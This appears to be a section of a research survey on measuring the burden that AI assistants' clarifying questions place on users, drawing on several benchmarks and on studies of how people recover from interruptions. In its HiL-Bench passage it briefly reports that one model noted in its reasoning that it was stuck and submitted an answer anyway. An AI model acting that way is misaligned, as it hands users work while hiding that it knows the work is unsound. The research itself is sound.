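| A skill | What the user can later do without help, and the time it took to learn |
| A decision or text of their own | Whether they still stand by it later, and time only if they wanted it quickly |
| The conversation itself | Whether they are glad of it afterwards, and not its length |

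Some users reveal their purpose by choosing a study mode or writing "quiz me" or "just the answer". Often, though, the request doesn't make the purpose clear. An engineer and a student may paste in the same equation, and the student may want the solution today and the method tomorrow. An assistant could ask the student once at the start of term and remember the answer, which would take far less of her time than a question with every problem. The company also needs to record the purpose before it looks at how long a session took, because otherwise it could reclassify every slow session as learning.

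Some wrong guesses about a user's purpose are harder to notice than others. A traveller who wants an errand done but gets a lesson on airline fares will complain at once. If the assistant simply does a student's homework for her, she will be pleased that night, and the loss will show up later in an exam the company never sees. When the purpose is unclear and asking isn't worth the bother, the company should leave the session out of its time score.

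## Measuring the burden of clarifying questions

The traveller with the cancelled flight spent three minutes telling her assistant whether she had to arrive that night and would accept a connection. If the assistant had guessed instead, she might have got a ticket for the next morning and spent much longer changing it. Answering a question takes some effort but may prevent a wrong result, so a lower clarification burden is only an improvement if the results don't get worse.

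### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its value of information, meaning how much better the result is likely to be if the assistant knows the answer. An assistant should ask if this benefit is greater than the cost of answering:

ask if *U*(ask) − *U*(proceed) > *c*

Here *U*(ask) is the expected value of the result if the assistant asks and uses the answer, *U*(proceed) is the expected value if it proceeds without asking, and *c* is the burden the question places on the user.

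If the answer would settle the matter, the left side is simply the chance of a wrong guess times the cost of correcting it. Suppose it would take the traveller 30 minutes to reverse an unwanted purchase and 1 minute to decide about the extra $90. The assistant should then ask if there is more than a 1 in 30 chance that she would refuse. If it wants to know whether she prefers a window seat, and she could change a wrong seat in 2 minutes, it should ask only if it is more likely than not to guess wrong. (The full cost of a question also includes the delay while it waits for an answer and the disruption to whatever else she is doing.)

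A clarifying question can be informative but have no value if the answer couldn't change what the assistant does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would teach the assistant something about her but couldn't change the choice, whereas asking when she has to arrive could.

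Huang and colleagues estimate the value of a question by running a task several times from the same point. In some runs the assistant asks the question, and in others it carries on as usual and may ask something else later. The question's estimated value is the difference in average results. This depends partly on the assistant, since even a good question wastes the user's time if the assistant ignores the answer. A small model trained on these comparisons got the highest average score in all ten of the study's test settings. But the method needs a simulated user who can repeat the task from the same point, which a real traveller rebooking a flight can't do, so most published measures are simpler.

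### Counting questions

The easiest measure is the number of questions per task, but it doesn't account for some questions being more useful than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as customer-service agents. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher, out of 100, than when it could ask none. GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points.

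A low count of clarifying questions can also mean that an assistant guesses too much. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, gave web-search agents research questions that were ambiguous at one or more steps. Qwen3.6-Max asked the fewest questions, 0.07 per task, and had the lowest accuracy, 12.3%, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked the most, 0.84 per task, and had the highest, 43.1%. Between these extremes, the count predicted accuracy poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 both asked about 0.6 questions per task, but their accuracy was 16.1% and 39.8%. Some models kept searching when they should have asked, which often worked even worse than guessing.

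It is also unclear what counts as one question. The traveller got two in a single message. Zhang and colleagues count messages, which averaged about two questions each. When limited to one message, agents on shopping tasks still learned 1.7 of the shopper's requirements per session, compared with 2.1 with no limit. Someone who gets three questions in one message is interrupted once but still has three things to think about.

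### Scoring whether they were the right questions

Judging whether a question was needed requires knowing what information the assistant lacked. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the information themselves. Their employer, Scale AI, which sells training data and tests for AI models, released the benchmark in April 2026. They took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Human experts then introduced 1,131 gaps, usually three to five per task.

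Some tasks leave out a value, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Others are ambiguous, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", or contradictory, such as one about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The experts rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching the files or using a common default. The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, a language model that has the missing answers. The simulated human answers only questions that target one of the gaps, and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

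The benchmark scores the questions in three ways:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / gaps planted

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. That is much closer to the precision than an ordinary average would be (44%), so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

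The table shows the results for database queries. An agent succeeds if at least one of three attempts is right.

| Model | Success with all information given | Success when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
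| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |

In software engineering, success fell from between 67% and 85% to between 1% and 9%.

Much of this fall comes from the design, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it will resolve all four gaps in a typical task 14% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3%. Ordinary requests may have fewer gaps, or gaps that a sensible guess would fill, so the results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use.

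The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked more questions on database tasks, but they were often too broad. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Asking everything at the start wouldn't have solved the problem. When Claude could read a database task but couldn't look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because most of the gaps only became apparent during the work. Some necessary questions will therefore arrive after users have moved on to something else.

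Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match what users want. Suppose one agent asks 50 questions, five of them relevant, and resolves all five gaps. It can finish the task, but its Ask-F1 is only 18%. Another agent asks one relevant question and leaves the other four gaps open. It is almost certain to fail, yet it scores 33%. A user who needed the task done would probably prefer the first agent, even if its questions were annoying, or do the work by hand. Ask-F1 also ignores how long each question takes to answer.

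Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. The model could ask five wasted questions for every useful one and still gain points. A company that thinks its users are less patient could raise the penalty.

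*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and helped the model complete more of these tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved the model's questions on software tasks, so it had learned something more general than which database details tend to be missing. The tests used only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

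### Newer models and details only the user knows

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking from late 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores are unlabeled but are probably the percentage of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original study for both kinds of task combined, so the new scores are only comparable with each other.

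Models still have trouble when the missing details concern the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. In one example, the user asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the usual restaurant in a record of 3,051 things the user has done, so asking which one it is counts as unnecessary. The record can't show what time the user wants to eat or how many people are coming, so the agent has to ask.

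Claude Opus 5 had the best recall, but it asked for only 44.3% of the details it had no other way of knowing. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so even the few questions models asked were often unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. In one kind of failure, an agent told to book a round trip accepted the travel dates the app had filled in.

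Ning and colleagues then told two of the models to look for missing details and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, while its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. It got everything right in 53.8% of the tasks, up from 39.2%. It also sent 1.13 more messages per task, or about eight for each additional task it got right. If a message takes half a minute to answer, each additional success takes about four minutes of the user's time, which is worthwhile for booking a flight but not for setting a reminder to buy milk.

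When agents had more of the user's history, they asked fewer questions whose answers were already in it, but they were no better at noticing what they still had to ask. Qwen 3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history.

In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 users with different ages, incomes and levels of expertise. These users put 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving something out or adding a condition. The nine agents tested asked fewer than one question for every four runs, and only 24% of their 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Some of the others may still have been useful, for example by checking a condition the user had mentioned.

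Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. On the users' requests, the average share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On the action tasks, such as sending an email, where it also received the original, complete instructions, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated user had answered with conditions that weren't in those instructions. The scoring still followed the original instructions, so an agent could lose points for respecting the new conditions.

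Asking first helped a lot in iPrefBench, but the agents in PersonaCUABench mostly failed for reasons other than missing information. When an agent did worse than it had on the original request, the cause was a requirement the user had never mentioned in only 17% of cases. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong, which a question at the start would seldom have prevented. Ning and colleagues also told the models to look for gaps first, while GPT-6 Astra had to ask a question whether or not it had found a gap.

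### Pricing each question

Precision treats a question as either relevant or not. Zhang and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, instead charge for each question according to how hard it is to read and how worthwhile it was to ask:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model judge rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A readable question is short, makes clear what the agent needs, and asks for one thing in plain words. A question has high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. The judge doesn't see the user's reply or the final result, which is sensible because a question can be worth asking even if the answer turns out to be what the agent expected.

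If the judge gives "Do you have to arrive tonight?" 16 for readability and 8 for value, the question's burden is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. A long message that asks the traveller to confirm her fare class and booking reference, both of which are in the airline's system, might score 8 and 2. Its burden is 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 units, although a simple count would treat the two messages as equal. Zhang and colleagues call the total for all the questions in a session its user-attention cost.

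Two annotators compared pairs of conversations to test the measure. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation that scored higher on the measure more tiring in 75% of their answers. The value of the questions alone predicted 73.6% of the answers, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, which suggests that people mind pointless questions much more than long ones.

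The annotators only read the conversations, though, and answering the questions may feel quite different. The traveller needed three minutes for two short questions because she had to check her calendar, and neither readability nor value accounts for that. The formula also caps the burden of a question at 3 units, so a request to find an old passport could never score much more than twice as high as "Do you have to arrive tonight?" Zhang and colleagues describe the units as a scale for comparing agents, not a measure of time. A company that can time its users' replies would find minutes easier to interpret, provided it can separate the time spent answering from the time before the user saw the question.

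### Limiting the number of questions

Putting a number on the burden of questions lets us compare it with what the questions achieve. Zhang and colleagues gave their eight agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of optional questions per session. The simulated customers had information that they would mention only if asked. The table compares the results with those of agents that had no such limit.

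| Maximum number of questions | Reduction in user-attention cost | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is a better measure of a question limit's effect than the third, which makes the limits look almost harmless. Agents that asked nothing still earned roughly 35 of the 49 points that agents with no limit earned, so most of the score didn't depend on questions. Limiting agents to one question removes about half of the gain from asking.

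Even so, the questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of cost, about half the average for all questions. If a point means one percentage point in the chance of success, and a failure means 25 minutes on the airline's website, then 1.8 points save the traveller about 27 seconds on average. If a unit of cost takes her longer than that, she would be better off without the additional questions.

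The best limit on the number of questions depends on the model. With no limit, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points per unit of burden, while none of the others gained more than 3.3. If users consider a unit of burden equal to losing 3 points, the three most efficient models do best with a limit of two or three questions and the other five with a limit of one. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

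A limit doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step they call memory-guided review. Before the agent sends a question, the same model checks it against a word-for-word record of what the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. With the same limits on questions, the review reduced the cost by about another 13% and hardly changed the score. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, it removed good and bad questions alike.

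The review also made mistakes that the user-attention cost doesn't reveal. On shopping tasks, it sometimes mistook an option on a product page for something the shopper wanted, and blocked the question that would have settled whether they wanted it. Shoppers had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. In that setting, asking too little was a bigger problem than asking too much. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting recall along with the value of the questions, because the value score covers only the questions an agent asked.

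They also tried a value-of-information rule. The agent listed several things the user might mean, estimated how likely each was, and asked a question only if it expected the answer to narrow them down enough. Under the same limits, its questions had lower value than those of agents without the rule, and it scored 4.6 points lower for the same cost. This doesn't refute the principle, because the rule measured how much the agent would learn rather than how much the result would improve. Such an agent might well ask which airline the user prefers even when both flights are on the same airline.

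Exchanges that the company's policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity or getting a mandatory confirmation, don't add to the user-attention cost or count towards the limit unless the same message also contains an optional question. Without this exemption, the limit could make an agent skip a safeguard, because an agent that has used up its questions is told to carry on with reasonable defaults. But the exemption also means that the user-attention cost leaves out part of the real burden, such as having to confirm the same order four times.

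The traveller's $90 question would be exempt from the limit only if the company required users to approve extra charges. Without that rule, an assistant limited to one message would have used it to ask about her arrival time and the connection, and would have had to decide about the money itself. A company should therefore settle which decisions always belong to the user before it limits the number of questions.

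### People check less after answering questions

None of these measures allows for the possibility that a question changes how carefully people check the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Is That Clear?* (2026). In their experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions with the help of an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before each answer. The researchers had prepared the answers, and two of every three broke one of the requirements listed on the screen. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the participant could install without help, as required, but that would arrive after the deadline.

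| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in another part. They may have felt that discussing a part had settled it, or they may have liked those parts better for following the preference they had just stated. The experiment can't separate these explanations. People's general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a company that surveyed its users about trust might miss the effect.

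The shorter reviews would count in favour of asking questions on a measure of active time. Some of that saving is real, because people who had answered questions had less reason to ask for changes. The share of answers for which they requested a different option fell from 19% to 11%. They saved the rest of the time by skipping checks, and may have to spend time on repairs later.

How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 5% of its answers are wrong and users accept 13 percentage points more of those, they accept fewer than one extra mistake per hundred answers. Getting answers that fit their wishes better could easily be worth that, unless the mistakes are serious. Participants in the experiment also didn't have to live with their decisions, and people might check answers more carefully when they are spending their own money.

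Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should more thoroughly check the parts of its answer that it has asked the user about. This would give the user no extra work, though they might wait longer. Companies that test clarifying questions should also count the mistakes that remain after the user has reviewed the answer, because a better first draft doesn't guarantee a better final result.

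### What simulated users can't show

Apart from this experiment, nearly all the results in this section come from language models playing the user. With simulated users, researchers can repeat the same task thousands of times and know exactly what information is missing. But a simulated user replies at once, never gets bored and usually knows the answer. Real users can be slower; the traveller, for example, took 12 minutes to notice her assistant's questions. They might also misunderstand a question, give an answer they later regret or abandon the task after the fourth question.

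Results can depend heavily on how talkative the simulated user is. In one test, Zhang and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one question and added memory-guided review. Together, these changes raised its score by 11.7 points when the simulated users revealed only what it asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when the users followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of simulated user is more realistic.

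Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in a well-known benchmark. The simulated customers were more polite and wordier than the people, and gave more complete information at the start, so an agent tested on them may need to ask fewer questions than it would with real customers. Ning and colleagues checked their simulated user and found that 96.6% of its replies answered exactly what the agent had asked and matched the user's profile. This shows that the simulated user followed its instructions, but not that people would answer the same way.

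Above all, a simulated user can't be used to measure the burden of a question, because answering takes it no effort. A company could run an experiment with its own users. Where a wrong guess is easy to undo, the assistant could skip a random share of the questions it was about to ask and make its best guess instead. The company could then compare how much active time people spent on the whole task, including any later repairs, with and without the question. This would directly measure the average value of asking across many users, without anyone having to rate the questions.

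## What an interruption costs

The traveller saved 14 minutes of active time on her first errand, but that figure doesn't include the time she needed to get back into her work. She would have left that work once to book on the airline's website, but she left it six times to use the assistant: to make the request, answer the questions, approve the price, check the booking, confirm the bag and read the hotel offer. If getting back into it took more than 2.8 minutes after each of the five extra interruptions, the assistant saved her no time.

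Published figures for how long people take to return to work after an interruption range from about half a second to nearly half an hour, mostly because researchers have timed different things.

### From the alert to the return

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) divides an interruption into phases. Suppose the traveller is writing a report when the assistant asks about the extra $90. The preparation phase runs from the alert until she switches to the chat, and she may use it to finish her sentence. The diversion phase starts with the switch and includes the minute she spends deciding about the price and anything else she looks at while she is away, such as her email. The resumption phase starts when she closes those windows and looks for the report, and ends when she is writing again where she left off.

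In *Managing Currents of Work*, González and Mark (2005) observed 36 office workers, who often asked an interrupting colleague to wait while they finished an email or a line of code. Many said this kept them from losing track of their ideas.

Resumption lag is the time a person takes to get back into a task after an interruption. Laboratory researchers usually measure it from when the task reappears on screen to the person's first action. Iqbal and Horvitz's resumption phase is much broader because it also includes time spent in other windows before returning to the task.

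### Why it takes time to pick up a task

The most influential explanation is the memory-for-goals model, which psychologists Altmann and Trafton published in 2002. In this model, every goal in a person's memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. A goal's activation rises each time the person uses it and falls while they are busy with something else, quickly at first and then more slowly. After an interruption, the person has to retrieve the old goal, which takes longer the further its activation has fallen. Rehearsing the goal during the interruption slows the decline, and cues such as a blinking cursor in a half-written sentence make retrieval easier.

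*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested the model with a deliberately dull task. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and they had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. When the recorder came back, they took 1.55 seconds on average to make their next click, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without an interruption. Interruptions therefore added about 0.6 seconds on average, and longer ones added more.

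A second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The results closely fit a logarithmic curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds)

The formula gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. Each doubling of the interruption adds only about 0.13 seconds, and most of the increase comes in the first 15 to 25 seconds. This may be why several earlier experiments, which compared longer interruptions, found that length made no difference. Mistakes also became more common. The students' first clicks departed from their usual sequence 2% of the time after a 3-second interruption, compared with 10% after 38 or 58 seconds.

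At 0.6 seconds each, the traveller's five extra returns would take her three seconds. But the students only had to remember which button came next. The cursor was where they had left it, and a card beside the screen gave the details of the programme they were recording. Someone who returns to a half-written argument has far more to reconstruct. Monk and colleagues also found that more demanding interruptions led to longer lags, presumably because they left less opportunity to rehearse. They drew no conclusions about interruptions of more than a minute.

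### Two weeks at Microsoft

Iqbal and Horvitz studied ordinary work by installing a logging program on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees, including developers, researchers, managers and administrators. Over two weeks, they collected 2,267 hours of activity. The program recorded which windows were open, when people switched between them, and when email or instant message alerts appeared.

| | Email | Instant messages |
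|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts answered within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average diversion | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time to resume after an immediate response | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |
| Further time to resume after a delayed response | 15 min 50 s | 12 min 2 s |

People who turned to an email immediately were therefore away from focused work on the original task for about 26 minutes on average. After 27% of alerts, more than two hours passed before they returned to the window they had just been using.

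These figures depend on two rules of thumb. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed the alert had caused the switch. They counted the original task as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds in its window, since a shorter visit might only be a glance while searching for something else.

The first rule seems reasonable, because the email switches that met it had an average delay of 2 seconds. If people had just happened to check their email around the same time, the delays would have been spread evenly over the 15 seconds and averaged about 7.5.

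But an alert can cause a switch without causing everything that follows. People who waited before turning to their email had more choice about when to leave their task, yet they took about as long to resume it, and the 43-second difference was not statistically significant. The long absence may be typical of any visit to the inbox, whatever prompted it. Everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked their email without an alert, so some alerts probably brought forward a visit that would have happened later anyway. A comparison group working without alerts would have shown how often this happened, but the study had none.

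The 26 minutes weren't all wasted. During a diversion people opened, wrote and sent emails at several times their usual rate, and someone had to answer those emails eventually. The averages are also hard to apply to a typical alert. The 16.5-minute average had a standard deviation of over 27 minutes, which suggests that a few very long absences raised it a great deal.

The two-hour figure is even harder to interpret because it covers any window in use during the 15 seconds before the switch. That could include a document the person had just finished, or a web page they had no reason to open again.

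One result does fit the memory-for-goals model. People took significantly longer to return to a window when other windows covered more than three quarters of it than when most of it was visible. A visible window may remind someone to go back to it, though people may also be more likely to cover windows they don't intend to return to soon.

According to Iqbal and Horvitz, employees felt in control of when they switched tasks, but they were largely unaware of how long they then spent on other things and underestimated it. Asking the traveller in a survey how much her assistant's messages had disrupted her afternoon could easily miss most of the disruption.

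### Where the 23 minutes come from

Articles about productivity often claim that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. The University of California, Irvine, where the underlying research took place, repeated on its website a Forbes article's claim that it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus".

Gloria Mark, who studies attention, reported in the slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008), that people resumed interrupted work after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. She gave the same figure in an interview with Gallup. Both the slides and the interview refer to a study in which researchers followed 36 office workers for three days each and timed everything they did to the second.

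*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports a closely related figure from a study of 24 office workers. The researchers grouped each person's activities into projects and measured the time between leaving a project and resuming it. The average was 25 minutes and 26 seconds, during which people worked on an average of 2.26 other projects.

People spent about 11 minutes on a project before they switched or someone interrupted them. At that rate, 2.26 other projects would take roughly 25 minutes, so they alone could account for nearly the whole gap. Multiplying two averages is crude, but the talk's figures give a similar result, with 1.92 projects at 10.5 minutes each making up about 20 of the 23 minutes. If a colleague draws someone into a 25-minute discussion about another client, the measured time is at least 25 minutes, even if that person refocuses instantly afterwards.

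In a podcast interview with Capuano, Mark described the figure as the time people take to return to the original project after working on others. In the popular version, people spend that time trying to concentrate rather than doing other work.

The averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Mark and colleagues counted only the 77% of interrupted work that people resumed on the same day, and excluded interruptions during the last hour. The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, so there is no reason to expect a typical interruption to last 25 minutes.

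Getting back into the work took time, but the researchers didn't measure it separately. Some people said they did something else until they remembered what they had been working on. One, a software tester, said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing." In other cases, new windows or papers had covered the cues that would have helped them remember.

About half of the interruptions were people interrupting themselves. The absences that followed averaged 29 minutes, compared with 23 after an interruption from outside, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Silencing an assistant would therefore leave many of its user's interruptions in place.

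### Interrupted people work faster

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* that people who were interrupted finished a task in less time than people who were not, after subtracting the time spent on the interruptions.

The researchers asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager who has just come back from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails. Nobody interrupted them during one batch, but during the other two a "supervisor" telephoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions concerned personnel matters in one of these batches and unrelated subjects in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party. Participants had to respond immediately. The researchers timed each batch and subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions.

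| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The interruptions made people about 10% faster, with no significant change in errors or politeness. Their emails were slightly shorter, but this probably explains only part of the difference, since with questions on the same subject the emails had 7% fewer words and took 11% less time. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions hurry to make up for the time they will lose. People may still have slowed briefly after each question and then more than made up for it.

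A company that measured only task time would therefore have counted the interruptions as an improvement. It could easily make this mistake by logging only the time employees spend working in a document, which leaves out the minutes they spend in a chat window, much as the researchers subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions. An assistant that interrupted people every two minutes might then appear to save them 10% of their time, and the data wouldn't show the extra stress and frustration.

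Measuring elapsed time would probably have shown the problem. The study doesn't report how long the interruptions lasted, but one every two minutes comes to about ten per batch. The participants saved between 2.2 and 2.5 minutes on the emails, so they finished later overall if each question took more than about 15 seconds. A phone call to work out how many hot dogs 240 employees need surely takes longer than that.

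The experiment also found that the subject of an interruption made no significant difference to time or stress. Office workers in the 2005 study, however, had said that interruptions about their current project helped them, while those about other projects were disruptive. Relevance may still matter in other cases. The supervisor's questions about personnel didn't help participants answer their emails, whereas an assistant that points out a mistake in the paragraph someone is writing might save them work.

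Short emails are easy work to speed up, but someone working on a difficult proof may be unable to compensate for interruptions by hurrying. Each batch of emails also took only about 20 minutes, so Mark and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions over a longer period or become even more stressed.

### Waiting for a break

How much an interruption disrupts someone also depends on when it comes. In experiments in the 2000s, Adamczyk, Bailey and Iqbal interrupted people at different points in a computer task. According to Iqbal and Horvitz, one result was that people took longer to resume the task and felt worse about it when interrupted during a period of high mental workload. *Counting the Wait* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that interruptions disrupt people less between subtasks than in the middle of one, and that random timing raises perceived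 workload.

The memory-for-goals model gives a plausible reason. A person in the middle of a calculation has to hold several numbers in mind, and loses them when interrupted. Once they have written down the result, they have much less to remember.

People often reach one of these breaks quickly. In the five minutes before an alert, the Microsoft employees switched windows 0.84 times a minute, or about once every 71 seconds. Not every switch marks the end of a subtask, but an assistant that held the traveller's $90 question until she next changed windows would typically delay it by about a minute. That delay matters little unless the last seats are about to sell out.

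The field data are less encouraging than the experiments. The employees who delayed their response to an alert often used the time to finish a paragraph, and presumably left at a more convenient moment than those who switched at once, but they didn't resume significantly sooner. Switching at a good moment may save a few seconds of remembering, or a little annoyance, without shortening the time people then spend in their inbox. The time taken to resume varies by half an hour from one interruption to the next, so a saving of a few seconds would be too small to detect.

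### Programmers and their assistants

A recent field study of programmers supports the advice to wait for a break, but it measured whether people welcomed a message, not how long they needed to recover from it.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. The programmers used it in their normal work for five days, and it made 229 offers. Some came right after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. The programmers took up 52% of the offers made at such breaks in the work and dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, for example after they had rejected an edit by the AI.

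Timing may not be the only reason for this gap. Someone who has just rejected one suggestion may be wary of the next, even at a convenient moment. The offers also differed in content, since those after a commit were for a review of the finished changes. A cleaner test would randomly send the same suggestion either immediately or at the next commit.

The programmers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for an answer they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what people were already thinking about. But the difference may also arise because programmers ask about harder problems than those an assistant raises on its own. The 45 seconds were spent on the suggestion itself, so they count as part of the diversion, not the resumption lag.

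In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students worked with an AI partner that could step in when they finished a block of code, ran the program or stopped typing for 30 seconds. The first two moments are breaks between subtasks, which the designers chose because earlier research had found interruptions less disruptive there. A pause in typing is a less reliable signal because the student may be stuck or thinking hard. The AI partner therefore waited longer before its next offer of help each time a student ignored one.

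An ignored message can still have a cost, since people have to look at it to decide that they don't need it.

Other research suggests that the effect of an interruption depends on the kind of programming. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues, who used wearable sensors to track programmers' stress. Demanding on-screen interruptions significantly increased the time people needed to understand code. Interruptions during code writing were associated with more stress than interruptions during other tasks. An evaluation of an assistant that timed only code writing would miss the delay in understanding code, and no measure of speed alone would capture the stress.

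Programmers also interrupt themselves, and *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than interruptions from outside. This matters for agents that take a few minutes to finish, because their users often leave to do something else. Pu and colleagues point out that these users have to keep an eye on the agent while trying to concentrate on the new task, because it may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. One of their interviewees reported often missing the moment when the agent finished, despite watching it closely.

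The same person found it easier to change tasks when their own mind wandered to the next one than when something prompted them to. That is one person's impression, and the studies of self-interruption give some reason to doubt it. The impression and the findings could both be true if leaving a task voluntarily feels easier but makes people stay away from it longer.

There is even less evidence on voice conversations. *Souffleur* (2026), which proposes a small display to help people resume an interrupted conversation with a voice assistant, found no earlier work that measured how they do so. A person returning to a document can see where they stopped, but speech leaves nothing to look at unless the assistant also shows it on a screen.

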